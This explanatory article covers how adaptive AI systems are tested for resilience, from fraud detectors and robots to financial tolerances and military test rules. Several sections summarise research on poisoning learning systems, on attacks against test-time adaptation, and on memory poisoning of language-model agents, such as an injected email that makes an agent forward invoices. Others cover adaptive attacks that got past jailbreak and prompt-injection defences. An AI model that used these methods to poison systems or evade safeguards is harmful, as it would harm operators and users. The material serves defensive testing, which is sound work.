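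The first kind of test carried over was the software reliability model. Engineers testing ordinary software record when each bug turns up. If new bugs become rarer, the cumulative count flattens out, and the engineers can estimate how many are left. Faddi's group applied the same models to the discovery of misclassifications. Reliability models with covariates (other quantities recorded alongside the errors) described the process more accurately than those without. The analogy with bugs is weak in one respect, because fixing a bug usually leaves the rest of the program alone, whereas retraining can change any of a model's answers and bring back an error that had disappeared.

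The second kind was the resilience model, which predicts the performance curve itself. The best of these was a multiple linear regression with interactions, meaning that the effect of one covariate can depend on another. With two covariates, such a model has the form

$$Q = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_{12}\, x_1 x_2$$

As an invented example, let $x_1$ be the share of incoming images that an attacker has altered and $x_2$ the number of rounds of retraining, and suppose the fitted model for accuracy is $Q = 0.95 - 0.5x_1 + 0.08x_1x_2$. If the attacker alters 40% of the images, accuracy starts at 75% and rises to about 85% after three rounds and 91% after five. An engineer could use this model to estimate how much retraining recovery will take, or to compare two training methods.

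After ten rounds, the same formula predicts an accuracy of 107%. A regression is reliable only within the range of its data, and a new type of attack can fall outside that range in ways that no covariate measures. The study covers one recogniser and two attacks, so it is better evidence that the method works than that its coefficients would apply to another system.

### A robot that learns on the job

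Faddi's group alternated between attack and repair. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025) studies CORAL, an industrial robot that learns to classify objects while it works. For each object, the robot either acts alone or asks a person to handle it and learns from the demonstration. Rimawi measures performance by the robot's ability to work alone.

A resilience curve for this robot has three states. In the steady state, the robot works mostly by itself. In the disruptive state, a change such as the lights going out makes its predictions unreliable, and it needs more help. In the final state, the disturbance is over, but performance can fall again because the robot has forgotten some of what it knew about objects in good light.

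If a learning system adapts to a disturbance, such as the lights going off, its performance can drop again when the disturbance ends. A tester who stops recording when performance first returns to normal, while the lights are still off, will miss this second drop.

Rimawi then tested three policies for choosing recovery actions that balance resilience against energy use. A one-agent policy scores each action on both goals and picks the one with the best weighted sum. A two-agent policy treats the goals as players in a game and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player could do better by changing only its own. A third policy uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which actions work best.

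The experiments comprised four runs with the real robot and more than 800 simulated ones for each of the three policies. The simulations used either darkness or a filter that redistributes the brightness in an image. Compared with the robot's built-in policy, the new policies shortened recovery, reduced swings between acceptable and unacceptable performance, and relied less on people. Reinforcement learning did best, followed by the two-agent policy. The new policies also increased carbon emissions because they need extra computing power. Repeated disturbances caused forgetting, but performance under the policies stayed steady.

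Four runs on a real robot can't establish a ranking of four policies, so most of the evidence has to come from the simulations. The choice of measure is a bigger concern. The robot stops asking for help when it is confident in its predictions. Confidence is supposed to track accuracy, but a model that has just adapted to strange data can be confident and wrong. The robot would then work alone more often, and its curve would rise while it put objects in the wrong bins. Testers can guard against this by regularly giving the robot objects whose correct class they know.

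### False recovery

Accuracy can also give a misleading picture of recovery. Suppose that a classifier sorts cases into a common class and a rare class, and that it starts with 95% accuracy on both. After a disturbance its accuracy drops, the classifier adapts, and average accuracy climbs back to 94.2%. On a resilience curve, that is more than 99% of normal. The figures for 1,000 cases are less reassuring:

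| | Common class (900 cases) | Rare class (100 cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Errors before | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Accuracy after adaptation | 98% | 60% | 94.2% |
| Errors after adaptation | 18 | 40 | 58 |

Total errors have risen by only eight, but errors on the rare class have risen eightfold. If the rare class is tumours or stolen cards, the system has not recovered in any useful sense.

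In general, if the rare class makes up a share $p$ of cases, a loss of $d$ points on it lowers the average by $pd$, and a gain of $g$ points on the common class raises the average by $(1-p)g$. Here the loss lowers the average by 3.5 points and the gain raises it by 2.7. A gain of 3.9 points on the common class would have hidden the loss completely. The rarer the class, the easier it is to hide a loss on it. When frauds are 0.2% of transactions, a detector that approves everything is 99.8% accurate, so the card issuer instead counts the frauds among the 100 most suspicious cards.

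Adaptation makes false recovery more likely, because an update can reduce average error by making small gains on common cases while doing much worse on rare ones. Testers can guard against this by drawing a separate curve for each class that matters and declaring a recovery only when every curve is above a minimum set in advance. This takes more data. With 100 rare cases, a measured accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points. With 10 cases, the standard error is about 15 points, and the tester can hardly tell 60% from 80%. The tester also has to know which classes to separate, so a type of fraud that nobody has identified won't have its own curve.

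False recovery can also hide an attack. According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), US Air Force tests detect an attack on an AI system if performance falls below the required range. If the required average accuracy were 94%, the classifier in the table would pass, even if an attacker had caused its errors on the rare class.

### Tolerances for wrong answers

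Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that financial regulators overlook a similar problem. For each important service, British financial firms must set an impact tolerance, which is the most disruption they could accept. They must also show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. For example, a bank might decide that card payments can be down for at most four hours. Shelby argues that such a limit suits systems that are either working or not, but that an AI model can fail without going down.

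Shelby gives the example of a lender that gradually starts lending to a new group of customers. Its credit model scores every application on time and all the availability monitors stay green, but its scores for the new customers become less and less accurate. Nobody records a breach, although the service was "continuously available and continuously wrong". The same silent decline can begin outside the firm, when a provider changes the model behind a service. Engineers who build distributed systems use the term "grey failure" when a component is neither fully working nor fully broken, and Shelby thinks AI makes this the normal case.

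He proposes that firms also set tolerances for wrong answers. The lender would monitor incoming applications and the calibration of its scores, meaning how well predicted risks match actual outcomes, and decide beforehand how much miscalibration counts as a failure. For instance, if the model gives a group of borrowers a 5% risk of default, the lender sets the limit at 8%, and 12% of them default, the service has failed even with perfect uptime. The lender has to apply the limit to new customers separately, because accurate scores for a large group of old customers would otherwise hide the problem.

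The second half of the remedy is a fallback, a rehearsed way of running the service without the model. To decide where a fallback matters most, a firm would rank its AI models by how critical each is to a service and how easily the firm could replace it. Rehearsal matters because staff may no longer be able to carry out a manual process that nobody has used for three years.

Shelby's diagnosis is convincing, but the problem may be more with how firms apply the rules than with the rules themselves. He says an impact tolerance can limit the "duration or extent" of a disruption, so a firm could already set one for wrong answers. He also observes that the people who check AI models for fairness and accuracy rarely share a risk register with the people who plan for outages.

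A more practical difficulty is that the lender learns its scores were wrong only when borrowers stop paying, perhaps a year later. Drift detectors can warn the lender much sooner by comparing new applications with old ones, but a change in the applications doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. A tolerance for wrong answers is therefore easiest to enforce where answers can be checked quickly, as when investigators phone cardholders.

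### What the US military requires

At a National Academies workshop, a participant asked about applying resilience tests to things that adapt. Another, Martinez, expected that such tests would probably become part of future requirements for AI. To some extent they have. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and covers operational tests, which examine whether a system is effective and suitable in realistic use, and live fire tests, which examine its survivability and lethality. Several of its rules deal with systems that change:

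- Test plans must state when, how and how often developers train the models, and whether any training takes place during the test itself.
- Testers must identify changes in performance and explain how they relate to earlier tests.
- They must characterise unexpected behaviour as the system "learns and changes its behavior" in response to its input data.
- Live fire tests must include data poisoning and other attacks aimed at AI.
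- Testers must support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode, and must enable timely detection of data drift.
- The programme manager must set criteria that trigger new tests once the system is in use.

The manual also requires an independent set of test data that shares no cases with the training data and that developers never see. This set should grow over time to cover more of the conditions the system will encounter. Adding cases makes the test more realistic but makes scores harder to compare over time. If accuracy falls from 92% to 88% after testers add 2,000 difficult images, the model may not have changed. Reporting a separate score on a fixed core of old cases would solve this.

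These rules would suit the fraud detector well, but they don't cover a drone that learns by trial and error or a chatbot that stores notes between sessions. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and expressly excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. Although it excludes generative AI, it requires test plans to consider hallucinations, which its glossary defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content.

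The exclusion was still in place in July 2026, when the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, showed the original version of the manual with no amendments. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises on tests during development, explains that results from one AI test are hard to generalise because small changes in input can alter the output and developers change configurations quickly. But it has a similar gap, since it introduces reinforcement learning and leaves a fuller discussion, along with the testing of generative AI, to future releases. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* listed no newer AI test guidebook by mid-2026.

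The department also planned to add an online appendix on AI-enabled systems to its cyber testing guidebook in August 2025, according to a briefing from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre. The appendix does not appear to be public.

### Three ways to recover

When an adaptive system's performance falls, the operator can restore a saved copy, retrain the model or switch to a simpler system. The right choice depends on whether the model's updates or changes in the outside world caused the drop, and the operator can often find out by running the saved copy alongside the current model.

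Suppose the card issuer's daily catch has dropped from 40 frauds to 25. For a week, the investigators split their 100 daily checks between the 50 cards that the current classifier ranks most suspicious and the 50 that a copy from three months ago ranks most suspicious. If the current classifier finds 12 frauds a day and the old copy finds 20, the updates have done harm and the issuer should restore the copy. If the old copy finds only 8, the updates have been helping against a new kind of fraud, and restoring the copy would make matters worse. In the notation of the release test, the comparison estimates $A(z_t, D_t) - A(z_0, D_t)$, with the saved copy as $z_0$. The issuer can't rely on existing labels for this comparison, because they come mostly from cards that the current classifier chose.

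**Restoring a saved copy** is quick, and the copy already has a test report. But the copy must include everything the system has learned. If a card issuer restores the weights from March but keeps cardholder profiles from June, nobody has tested that combination. Restoring also fails if the cause is still in the training data. If the issuer restores the March classifier on Monday and the usual training job runs on Sunday, it may have the same bad classifier again the following week. Engineers need to stop the updates and remove the suspect data before resuming updates.

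**Retraining** is the only one of the three remedies that can teach the model about a new kind of fraud. It needs enough correct labels, which take time to arrive and which an attacker may have tampered with. It also produces a new model that needs its own release test. Department of Defense testers must allow for the possibility that repeated training runs on the same data might produce different models. Because retraining is a form of adaptation, it can end in a false recovery.

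**Switching to a simpler system** bypasses the learned model. The issuer might block foreign purchases above €500 on any card that has never left the country. Poisoned training data can't affect this fixed rule, and staff can put it into use within minutes. But if a broken feed reports the wrong country for every purchase, the rule will fail along with the classifier. Rules also go out of date, and they can raise far more alerts than the 100 a day that the issuer can investigate.

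A fallback is worth using only if it does better than the damaged model. If the fallback rules find 15 frauds a day, the issuer should keep a classifier that still finds 25 and drop one that finds 10. A natural limit on wrong answers is therefore the point where the classifier does only as well as the rules, but the issuer has to measure the rules regularly to know where that point is.

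## How is an adaptive system tested against attacks on its learning?

A thief who makes a stolen-card purchase look ordinary gets that one purchase past the fraud detector without changing the detector, and blocking the card ends the matter. A gang that poisons the training data changes the detector itself. The change remains after the gang's last purchase, can grow with each weekly retraining, and affects every cardholder, including people whose cards the gang never used.

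A tester therefore has to feed the system poisoned data, let it update, and then measure how it handles cases the attacker hasn't altered. Scoring its answer to a malicious input isn't enough. The measurements have to continue long enough to show whether the harm grows, stays the same or fades.

### What the test has to specify

The outcome depends heavily on what the tester lets the attacker do. "The poisoning failed" may mean that the system is hard to poison, or that the tester gave the attacker three purchases and a week. A sound test report states at least five things:

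| What to state | Example for a test at the card issuer |
|---|---|
| The attacker's knowledge | The gang knows the type of classifier and the retraining schedule but not the weights |
| The share of data the attacker controls | 0.5% of the transactions that the issuer eventually labels genuine |
| The duration | Eight weekly retrainings, then eight more without poison |
| The harm measured | The share of the gang's later thefts that get through, and the overall daily catch |
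| Time to detection and recovery | Days until staff notice, and days until a clean classifier is back in use |

Researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker can see the model's current weights. A grey-box attacker has only partial information, such as the public version of the model that the operator started from. A black-box attacker sees only the system's answers.

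The choice of harm matters because a sensible gang wants the detector to miss one kind of theft without attracting attention by lowering the overall catch. The overall catch can hide this failure, just as it can hide a false recovery.

### Dragging an average

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses gradual poisoning of a detector simple enough for exact calculation. The detector flags any new point more than a distance $r$ from $c$, the mean of the data it has accepted. Otherwise, it accepts the point and updates $c$. Such detectors have protected computer networks, where each point represents a request to a server.

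The attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies outside the radius. Sending it immediately would set off the alarm, so the attacker first sends harmless requests that lie just inside the boundary, in the direction of the malicious one. The detector accepts each one and moves its mean a little, which also moves the boundary, so the next request can lie slightly further out.

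In the worst case, every accepted point comes from the attacker and lies exactly on the boundary. Let $D_i$ be the distance the mean has moved after $i$ such points, measured in radii, where the initial mean is computed from $n$ ordinary points. How $D_i$ grows depends on the detector's memory.

With a fixed memory, the detector gives each new point a weight of $1/n$ and shrinks the weight of everything older to make room. Each attack point is one radius from the current mean, so it moves the mean by $1/n$ of a radius:

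$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

With an ever-growing memory, the detector never discards anything, so each new point counts for less than the one before:

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \approx \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Solving for $i$ gives the number of points the attacker needs. With $n = 1{,}000$, the results are:

| Distance to move the mean | Fixed memory | Ever-growing memory |
|---|---|---|
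| 0.18 radii | 180 points | about 200 points |
| 1 radius | 1,000 points | about 1,700 points |
| 3 radii | 3,000 points | about 19,000 points |
| 5 radii | 5,000 points | about 147,000 points |

The growing memory looks far safer, but it is also far slower to learn about legitimate changes. Suppose that ordinary traffic shifts to a new average that the detector still accepts. Under the same update rules, the fixed memory closes 90% of the gap after about 2,300 points, while the growing memory needs 9,000. The more points the growing memory holds, the more slowly both attacks and legitimate changes move its mean. Once it holds 100,000 points, an attacker needs about 1.9 million more to move the mean by three radii, but the detector also needs 900,000 ordinary points to catch up with a legitimate change, so it has largely stopped adapting.

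The top row of the table is closest to practice. Kloft and Laskov measured 20 kinds of real exploit against web traffic recorded at a German research institute, and all lay between 0.06 and 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At that distance, the growing memory loses most of its adaptability, yet the attacker has to send only about 10% more points.

### When the attacker controls only part of the data

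A more useful protection comes from other people's traffic. Suppose that the attacker sends a share $\nu$ of the points and that the rest are ordinary points centred on the original mean. With a fixed memory, the average movement per point is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\nu - (1-\nu)D\right]$$

The attacker's push is constant, but the pull of ordinary traffic gets stronger as the mean moves away. They balance at

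$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker with 10% of the traffic can therefore move the mean by at most 0.11 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. The length of the memory affects how soon the mean reaches this limit, but not the limit itself. So an operator who can keep any one party's share of the training data small makes the system more resistant to this attack without slowing down learning.

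The limit assumes that the detector always accepts ordinary requests. If the mean moves far enough, some ordinary requests fall outside the radius, the detector rejects them, and they no longer pull the mean back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that when false alarms exceed a set rate, the operator reloads a safe state and pauses the updates. With a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, the attacker with 10% of the traffic can move the mean by at most about 0.12 radii on average. To estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, the operator can hold new data back, for example for a day, before the detector learns from it. The analysis does not consider that an attacker who only wants to stop the detector from adapting could try to set off false alarms on purpose.

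For the web-traffic data, the formula predicted that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit. Kloft and Laskov then simulated the attack for an exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%. It failed when the attacker controlled 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

Few tests of learning systems match a prediction this closely, and this one did because the detector only computes an average. Nobody has an equally simple formula for a deep neural network. Fifteen per cent of the traffic would be expensive to generate on a busy shopping site, but on a server that gets 200 requests a day it is 30 requests.

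### Malicious images in a shared batch

Test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts itself to the unlabelled inputs it receives, gives an attacker a faster way to interfere with the model. Many image classifiers process inputs in batches and rescale their internal signals using the mean and spread of the current batch. A few extreme images can shift that scale for every other image in the batch, including those from other users.

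Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, were the first to test such an attack. They used batches of 200 photographs with artificial noise, blur or bad weather. In each of 375 trials, they tried to make the model give a random wrong label to one photograph they had not tampered with. With 10 malicious images in the batch, they succeeded in 93% to 99% of trials, depending on which of six adaptation methods the model used. On a set of small images in ten classes, 10 malicious images succeeded only about a quarter of the time, and it took 40 to raise the success rate above 80%.

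Wu's group also tested defences. Starting from a model trained to withstand manipulated images helped a lot against small numbers of malicious images, but attacks using 32 of them still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Mixing the batch's mean and spread with values saved from training also helped, since an attacker can't alter the saved values.

The attacker in these experiments had unusually broad access and could see the model's current weights and everyone else's images in the batch. The researchers gave a malicious insider as an example of someone with such access. The main attack worked by shifting the batch's mean and spread, which the model recalculates for the next batch. The results are therefore strong evidence that an attack can affect other users, but weaker evidence that the effect persists.

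Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that such assumptions exaggerate the danger. In their setup, the attacker has only the original model, can't see other users' images, and has to attack while the model is adapting. Every query, including harmless ones, counts towards the attacker's budget. They tested Wu's attack and several others under these rules. The table gives error rates on other users' images from the ten-class set.

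| | No attack | Wu's attack, adjusted to the rules | Su's strongest attack on Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, a simple method that makes the model's answers more confident | 20% | 26% | 74% |
| CoTTA, which averages its weights over time | 16% | 18% | 18% |
| The same type of model without adaptation | 44% | 44% | 44% |

Tests of adaptive systems often need the comparison in the bottom row. Switching off CoTTA to avoid poisoning would raise the error rate from 18% under attack to 44% all the time. With Tent, however, adapting under attack produces more errors than not adapting.

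Keeping the current weights secret gave little protection. Su's group trained a stand-in model on the answers the attacker received and used it to design the malicious images. Against Tent, this worked as well as having the real weights. *R.I.P* (2024) describes an attack that needs only queries and answers. The attacker keeps reusing images from one class that the model has already misclassified, aiming to make the model collapse.

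Su's group then added defences to the simple method one at a time. Under the attack that had caused a 74% error rate, skipping updates on images the model was unsure about cut the rate to 36%. Requiring consistent answers on altered copies of the same image cut it to 20%. The group next added a moving average of the weights, in which each update counts for one part in a thousand. This is the fixed-memory rule from the anomaly detector with $n = 1{,}000$, and it resists manipulation here too because it changes slowly.

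### An attack that leaves the average alone

Su's reassuring figures are average error rates, but an attacker may not care about the average. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) keeps the restrictions on access but changes the attacker's goal. The attacker chooses a visual mark, such as a small patch, and tries to make the adapting model give a chosen wrong label to any image that carries it and treat all other images normally.

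On the ten-class set, the attack succeeded on 79% to 96% of marked images across five adaptation methods, compared with a baseline of about 3% without an attack. The model's mix of predicted labels stayed close to normal, so an operator watching for a sudden excess of one label would have noticed very little. Skipping images the model was uncertain about did not help, because the model was more confident on the malicious images than on ordinary ones.

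Two other defences had mixed results. MedBN uses the median of the batch in place of the mean. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which proposes a newer defence, explains that this gives a small number of harmful images less influence. The attack still succeeded about 80% of the time against MedBN. Averaging the weights over time cut the success rate to about 13%, but it rose to about 41% when Nguyen and Nguyen blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious images while designing them.

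### Poisoned memories in language-model agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to read email or make payments. Many agents store notes between sessions, and anyone whose text the agent reads may be able to get that text into the notes. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely states that the user wants copies of invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the false preference might leak all later invoices too, even after the email is gone.

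Planting a false note in an assistant's memory can be easy. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid false facts about the user in documents, web pages and other outside material. Assistants stored these facts up to 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 95% with Kimi-K2.6. But a stored note does harm only if the assistant later retrieves it and acts on it, so a test has to track storage, retrieval and action.

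*MemoryDojo*, by Yang's group, tests five agent memory systems against poisoned text. The systems store information in different forms, such as linked notes or extracted facts. The group combined office, travel, banking and messaging tasks into 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions. In the standard test, they added one piece of poisoned text to one tool result in the first session and did not intervene again. Each later session started with only the task and whatever the memory system retrieved.

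In the sequences that stayed within one type of task, four of the five systems stored the poison in some form at least 98% of the time, and the fifth did so 61% of the time. Retrieval varied much more, from 33% to 90% of later tasks. The agent usually ignored the poison it retrieved. With untuned poison, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of the runs, depending on the memory system.

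The group then had a second language model improve the poison. This model received a description of the memory system, tried its versions on practice tasks and revised them. The range rose to 30–71%.

| Memory system | Success in the session where the poison arrives | Success per later task | Runs with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 44% | 71% |
| Memora | 25% | 30% | 67% |
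| Letta | 26% | 46% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 21% | 40% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 9% | 30% |

In all five systems, the improved poison worked more often on a later task than in the session where it arrived. The opposite was true of the plain poison. A tester who stopped after the first session would have given Graphiti a 4% failure rate and missed that the improved poison later succeeded in 30% of runs.

The poison also spread, because an agent that follows a poisoned instruction may write a new note about what it did, and that note can carry the instruction too. Of the later A-MEM sessions that retrieved the improved poison, 63% retrieved at least one such copy, so deleting the original note is not enough to remove the poison. The benchmark has no defender, so it does not measure time to detection and recovery. Yang and colleagues leave the systematic testing of defences to future work.

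Test conditions changed even the ranking of the systems. In long sequences that mixed types of task, the poison lasted longest in Letta, where it still influenced about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, when its effect on the other four systems had faded. But when the group first filled the memories with about 50 harmless conversations, Letta's later failures dropped to zero. The effect on every other system weakened as well, presumably because the poison had more competition for retrieval. Memora then had the worst result, with the poison affecting 5% of later tasks but 45% of runs. The 45% is the more relevant figure for someone worried about a single fraudulent payment.

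*MemPoison* (2026) finds that inspecting notes before the agent stores them is a much less effective defence when the attack goes beyond directly corrupting a memory. Some notes look harmless alone and do damage only in combination with others, or only in certain situations. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents that store and retrieve more readily do better on long tasks but are also easier to poison, a trade-off much like the anomaly detector's.

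### Why the attacker has to adapt to the defence

Nguyen and Nguyen's first result against weight averaging was 13%, which made the defence look fairly successful, but adding blurring and cropping to the attack tripled the figure. A test with a fixed set of attacks can't reveal this kind of weakness, because it doesn't adapt to the defence as a real attacker would.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published computer vision defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. The designers knew they should attack their own defences and had tried to, but Tramèr's group got past all thirteen. No single strategy would have worked against all of them, and the group concluded that this kind of test cannot be automated.

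The same thing happened to defences for language models a few years later. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material it reads). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Nasr's group repeatedly proposed attacks, scored them and modified the best, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

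| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks the text that the model should trust | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, and 71% of the time against PIGuard, a filter. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request and checks whether it takes the same actions. An automated search got past MELON 76% of the time when given no information about it, and 95% of the time when given a description of how it worked. On a selected set of cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in every case. Automated attacks have therefore improved more than Tramèr's group expected, but in 2025 they still missed attacks that people found.

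Each of these attacks targeted a single task rather than a system's learning. They are still relevant because poisoned memories often begin as prompt injections, and *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* finds that existing defences against injection only partly protect against memory poisoning.

A fixed set of test attacks can also become misleading, because the system may learn from them. Suppose the card issuer keeps a library of 50 poisoning attacks and replays it every quarter. If the detector's training data includes past attacks, its score will probably improve each time, whether or not it has become harder for a new gang to poison. The tester needs to design new attacks against the current version, using the same budget each quarter so that the results remain comparable.

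### How strong should the attacker be?

Nasr's group allowed attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. They consider a defence insecure if it falls to a day's work on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors. Defenders can reasonably object that an attacker with unlimited resources will beat almost anything. The group accepts that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

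Other objections concern the attacker's access. Su's group showed how much an attack can weaken when the attacker can't see other users' data. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier memory attack because it works only after the agent has stored the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would stop it.

The two sides are talking about different resources, so they disagree less than they seem to. An attacker can do the computing on a copy of the system or a stand-in model, where the operator can't see or limit it. Influence over the system's data is much harder to get. The attacker has to send real traffic, open real accounts or place text where the agent will read it, all of which the operator can count and sometimes cap. A tester should therefore assume that the attacker has ample knowledge and computing power, but set strict limits on the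 number of queries and the share of data the attacker can influence.

Testing several shares is also better than trying to pick the right one. The card issuer could run its eight-week test with the gang controlling 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% of the transactions labelled genuine, and find the share at which the gang's thefts start getting through. If that share is 0.5%, and the issuer labels 2 million transactions genuine each week, the gang needs 10,000 undisputed purchases a week. Fraud investigators can judge whether any gang could make that many.

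## What goes wrong when a system adapts without an attacker, and can tests foresee it?

The card issuer's fraud detector can get worse even if no gang targets it. A holiday may change how people shop, labels may come in late, or retraining may weaken something that used to work. Stress tests are meant to find such failures.

In *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026), de la Chica, Vera and Rodíguez ran a test of this kind on language models that assess the risks facing a bank. They generated 50 clear requests and ten harder versions of each, with contradictory claims, too many caveats and ratios, ambiguous references and out-of-date figures. An automated judge then marked the answers of five set-ups. A single model scored 32% lower on the harder requests. Three analyst models working separately, with a fourth combining their answers, scored 35% lower, so the extra models gave no protection against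 bad input. The comparison between set-ups is more informative than the size of either drop, because the judge deducted marks for ignoring contradictions and out-of-date figures, and a clear request offers few chances to make those mistakes.

### Testing on later data

For a system that stays in use for years, the most important change in conditions is the passage of time, which many tests hide. Suppose the card issuer shuffles a year of transactions, trains a classifier on 80% of them and tests it on the rest. A scam that ran for one week in November, with 500 purchases, will put about 400 in the training data and 100 in the test. Recognising those 100 raises the classifier's score, but in real use it would have had no examples of the scam when the first purchases came in. A time-ordered split avoids this by training on January to September, say, and testing on October to December.

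*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) measured how much difference this makes on six tasks. The first column shows scores on held-out examples from the training years, and the second shows scores on examples from later years.

| Task | Same period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Gender from a school yearbook portrait | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use from a satellite image | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% |
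| Death in hospital (ranking score) | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| News topic from a headline | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Research field from a paper's title | 53.8% | 45.9% |

The ranking score is the chance that the model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random one who survived.

We can't infer from these drops how common the problem is, because Yao's group chose data sets on which performance fell substantially. They do show that a model can score well on shuffled data and poorly on later data. The decline isn't always steady. On the yearbook task, models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on 1991–1996 than on 1981–1986. Accuracy in the worst later period was 63%, well below the 79.5% average, so testing on a single later year could have given a misleading result.

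The group tried 13 training methods, several designed for changing data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training. One of the simplest was to train on the years in order instead of all at once, which gives recent data more influence on the model. This raised accuracy from 46% to 50% on paper titles but lowered it from 54% to 44% on satellite images.

For systems that keep retraining, *Wild-Time* has a second test. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the accuracy in period $j$ of the model trained up to period $i$. With $T$ models, each tested on the next $K$ periods, the score is

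$$\frac{1}{TK}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=i+1}^{i+K} R_{i,j}$$

With weekly retraining and $K=1$, the card issuer learns how each classifier does in its first week. With $K=4$, it also learns how long a classifier remains usable if the next few retraining jobs fail.

### Updates that make a system worse

A time-ordered test can still miss harm from updates unless it compares the updated model with the old one. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *ContinualDrive* for two planners, the software that chooses a self-driving car's path. They fine-tuned the deployed version of each planner on seven groups of recorded traffic scenarios, one group after another. These updates were deliberate and made offline, not while the car was driving.

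The table gives simulated driving scores for one of the planners after all seven updates. Its score before any update was 0.823.

| Update method | Forward order, first run | Forward order, second run | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain all the weights | 0.538 | 0.488 | 0.679 |
| Train only small added modules | 0.318 | 0.364 | 0.776 |
| Added modules, with old examples mixed in | 0.828 | 0.824 | 0.786 |

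The two forward runs differ only in their random seed, and their scores are close. Reversing the order of the groups changed the scores much more. With added modules alone, the planner's average score was about 0.79 after each of the first six forward updates, then fell to 0.32 after the seventh. The updated planner failed 28 of the 48 test scenarios that the deployed planner had passed. Someone who had watched the first six updates would have had little reason to expect this.

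Across 24 runs with both planners, no update method measurably improved on the deployed planner in simulated driving. Training on all seven scenario types at once recovered much of the lost performance but still didn't beat the deployed planner. Because the updates were split by scenario type rather than by month, the results reflect the order of updates, not the effect of time.

Two common measurements would have hidden the damage. The first compares the planner's proposed path with the path a human driver took, without letting the planner drive. On this measure the other planner, PlanTF, did better than its deployed version in 6 of 12 runs, but when it drove in simulation, where its choices affected what happened next, it did worse in all 12.

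The second is the usual measure of forgetting, which compares the final model with the same model just after it learned each group. Let $\Delta_{\text{end}}$ be the average change from the deployed model to the model that has just learned a group, and $B$ the average change from that point to the end, over the six earlier groups. The total change is

$$\Delta_{\text{fin}} = \Delta_{\text{end}} + \tfrac{6}{7}B$$

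If a planner scores 0.80 when deployed, 0.60 just after an update on some scenarios and 0.60 at the end, it shows no forgetting by this measure, although it has lost a quarter of its score. PlanTF behaved much like this, since its loss was already present just after the updates and $B$ showed no detectable change.

### When data arrive in an awkward order

Li's group could choose the order of its updates. A model with test-time adaptation has to take its unlabelled inputs as they arrive.

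An invented example shows why the order of inputs matters. Suppose one of a classifier's internal signals averages 2 for cats and 8 for dogs, and the network subtracts the average of the current batch. In a batch that is half cats and half dogs, the average is 5, so cats come out at −3 and dogs at +3. In a batch of only dogs, which a security camera outside a kennel will often produce, the average is 8, so the dogs come out at 0. The adjustment has removed the difference that the classifier needs.

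*On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) separates this problem, correlation between neighbouring inputs, from distribution shift, such as a change from clear weather to fog. A hundred consecutive frames of the same bus are correlated in any weather. A tester needs to vary both, because a method that handles one may fail on the other. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), which compared ten methods, found that dependence on earlier batches also makes it very hard to choose a method's settings in advance.

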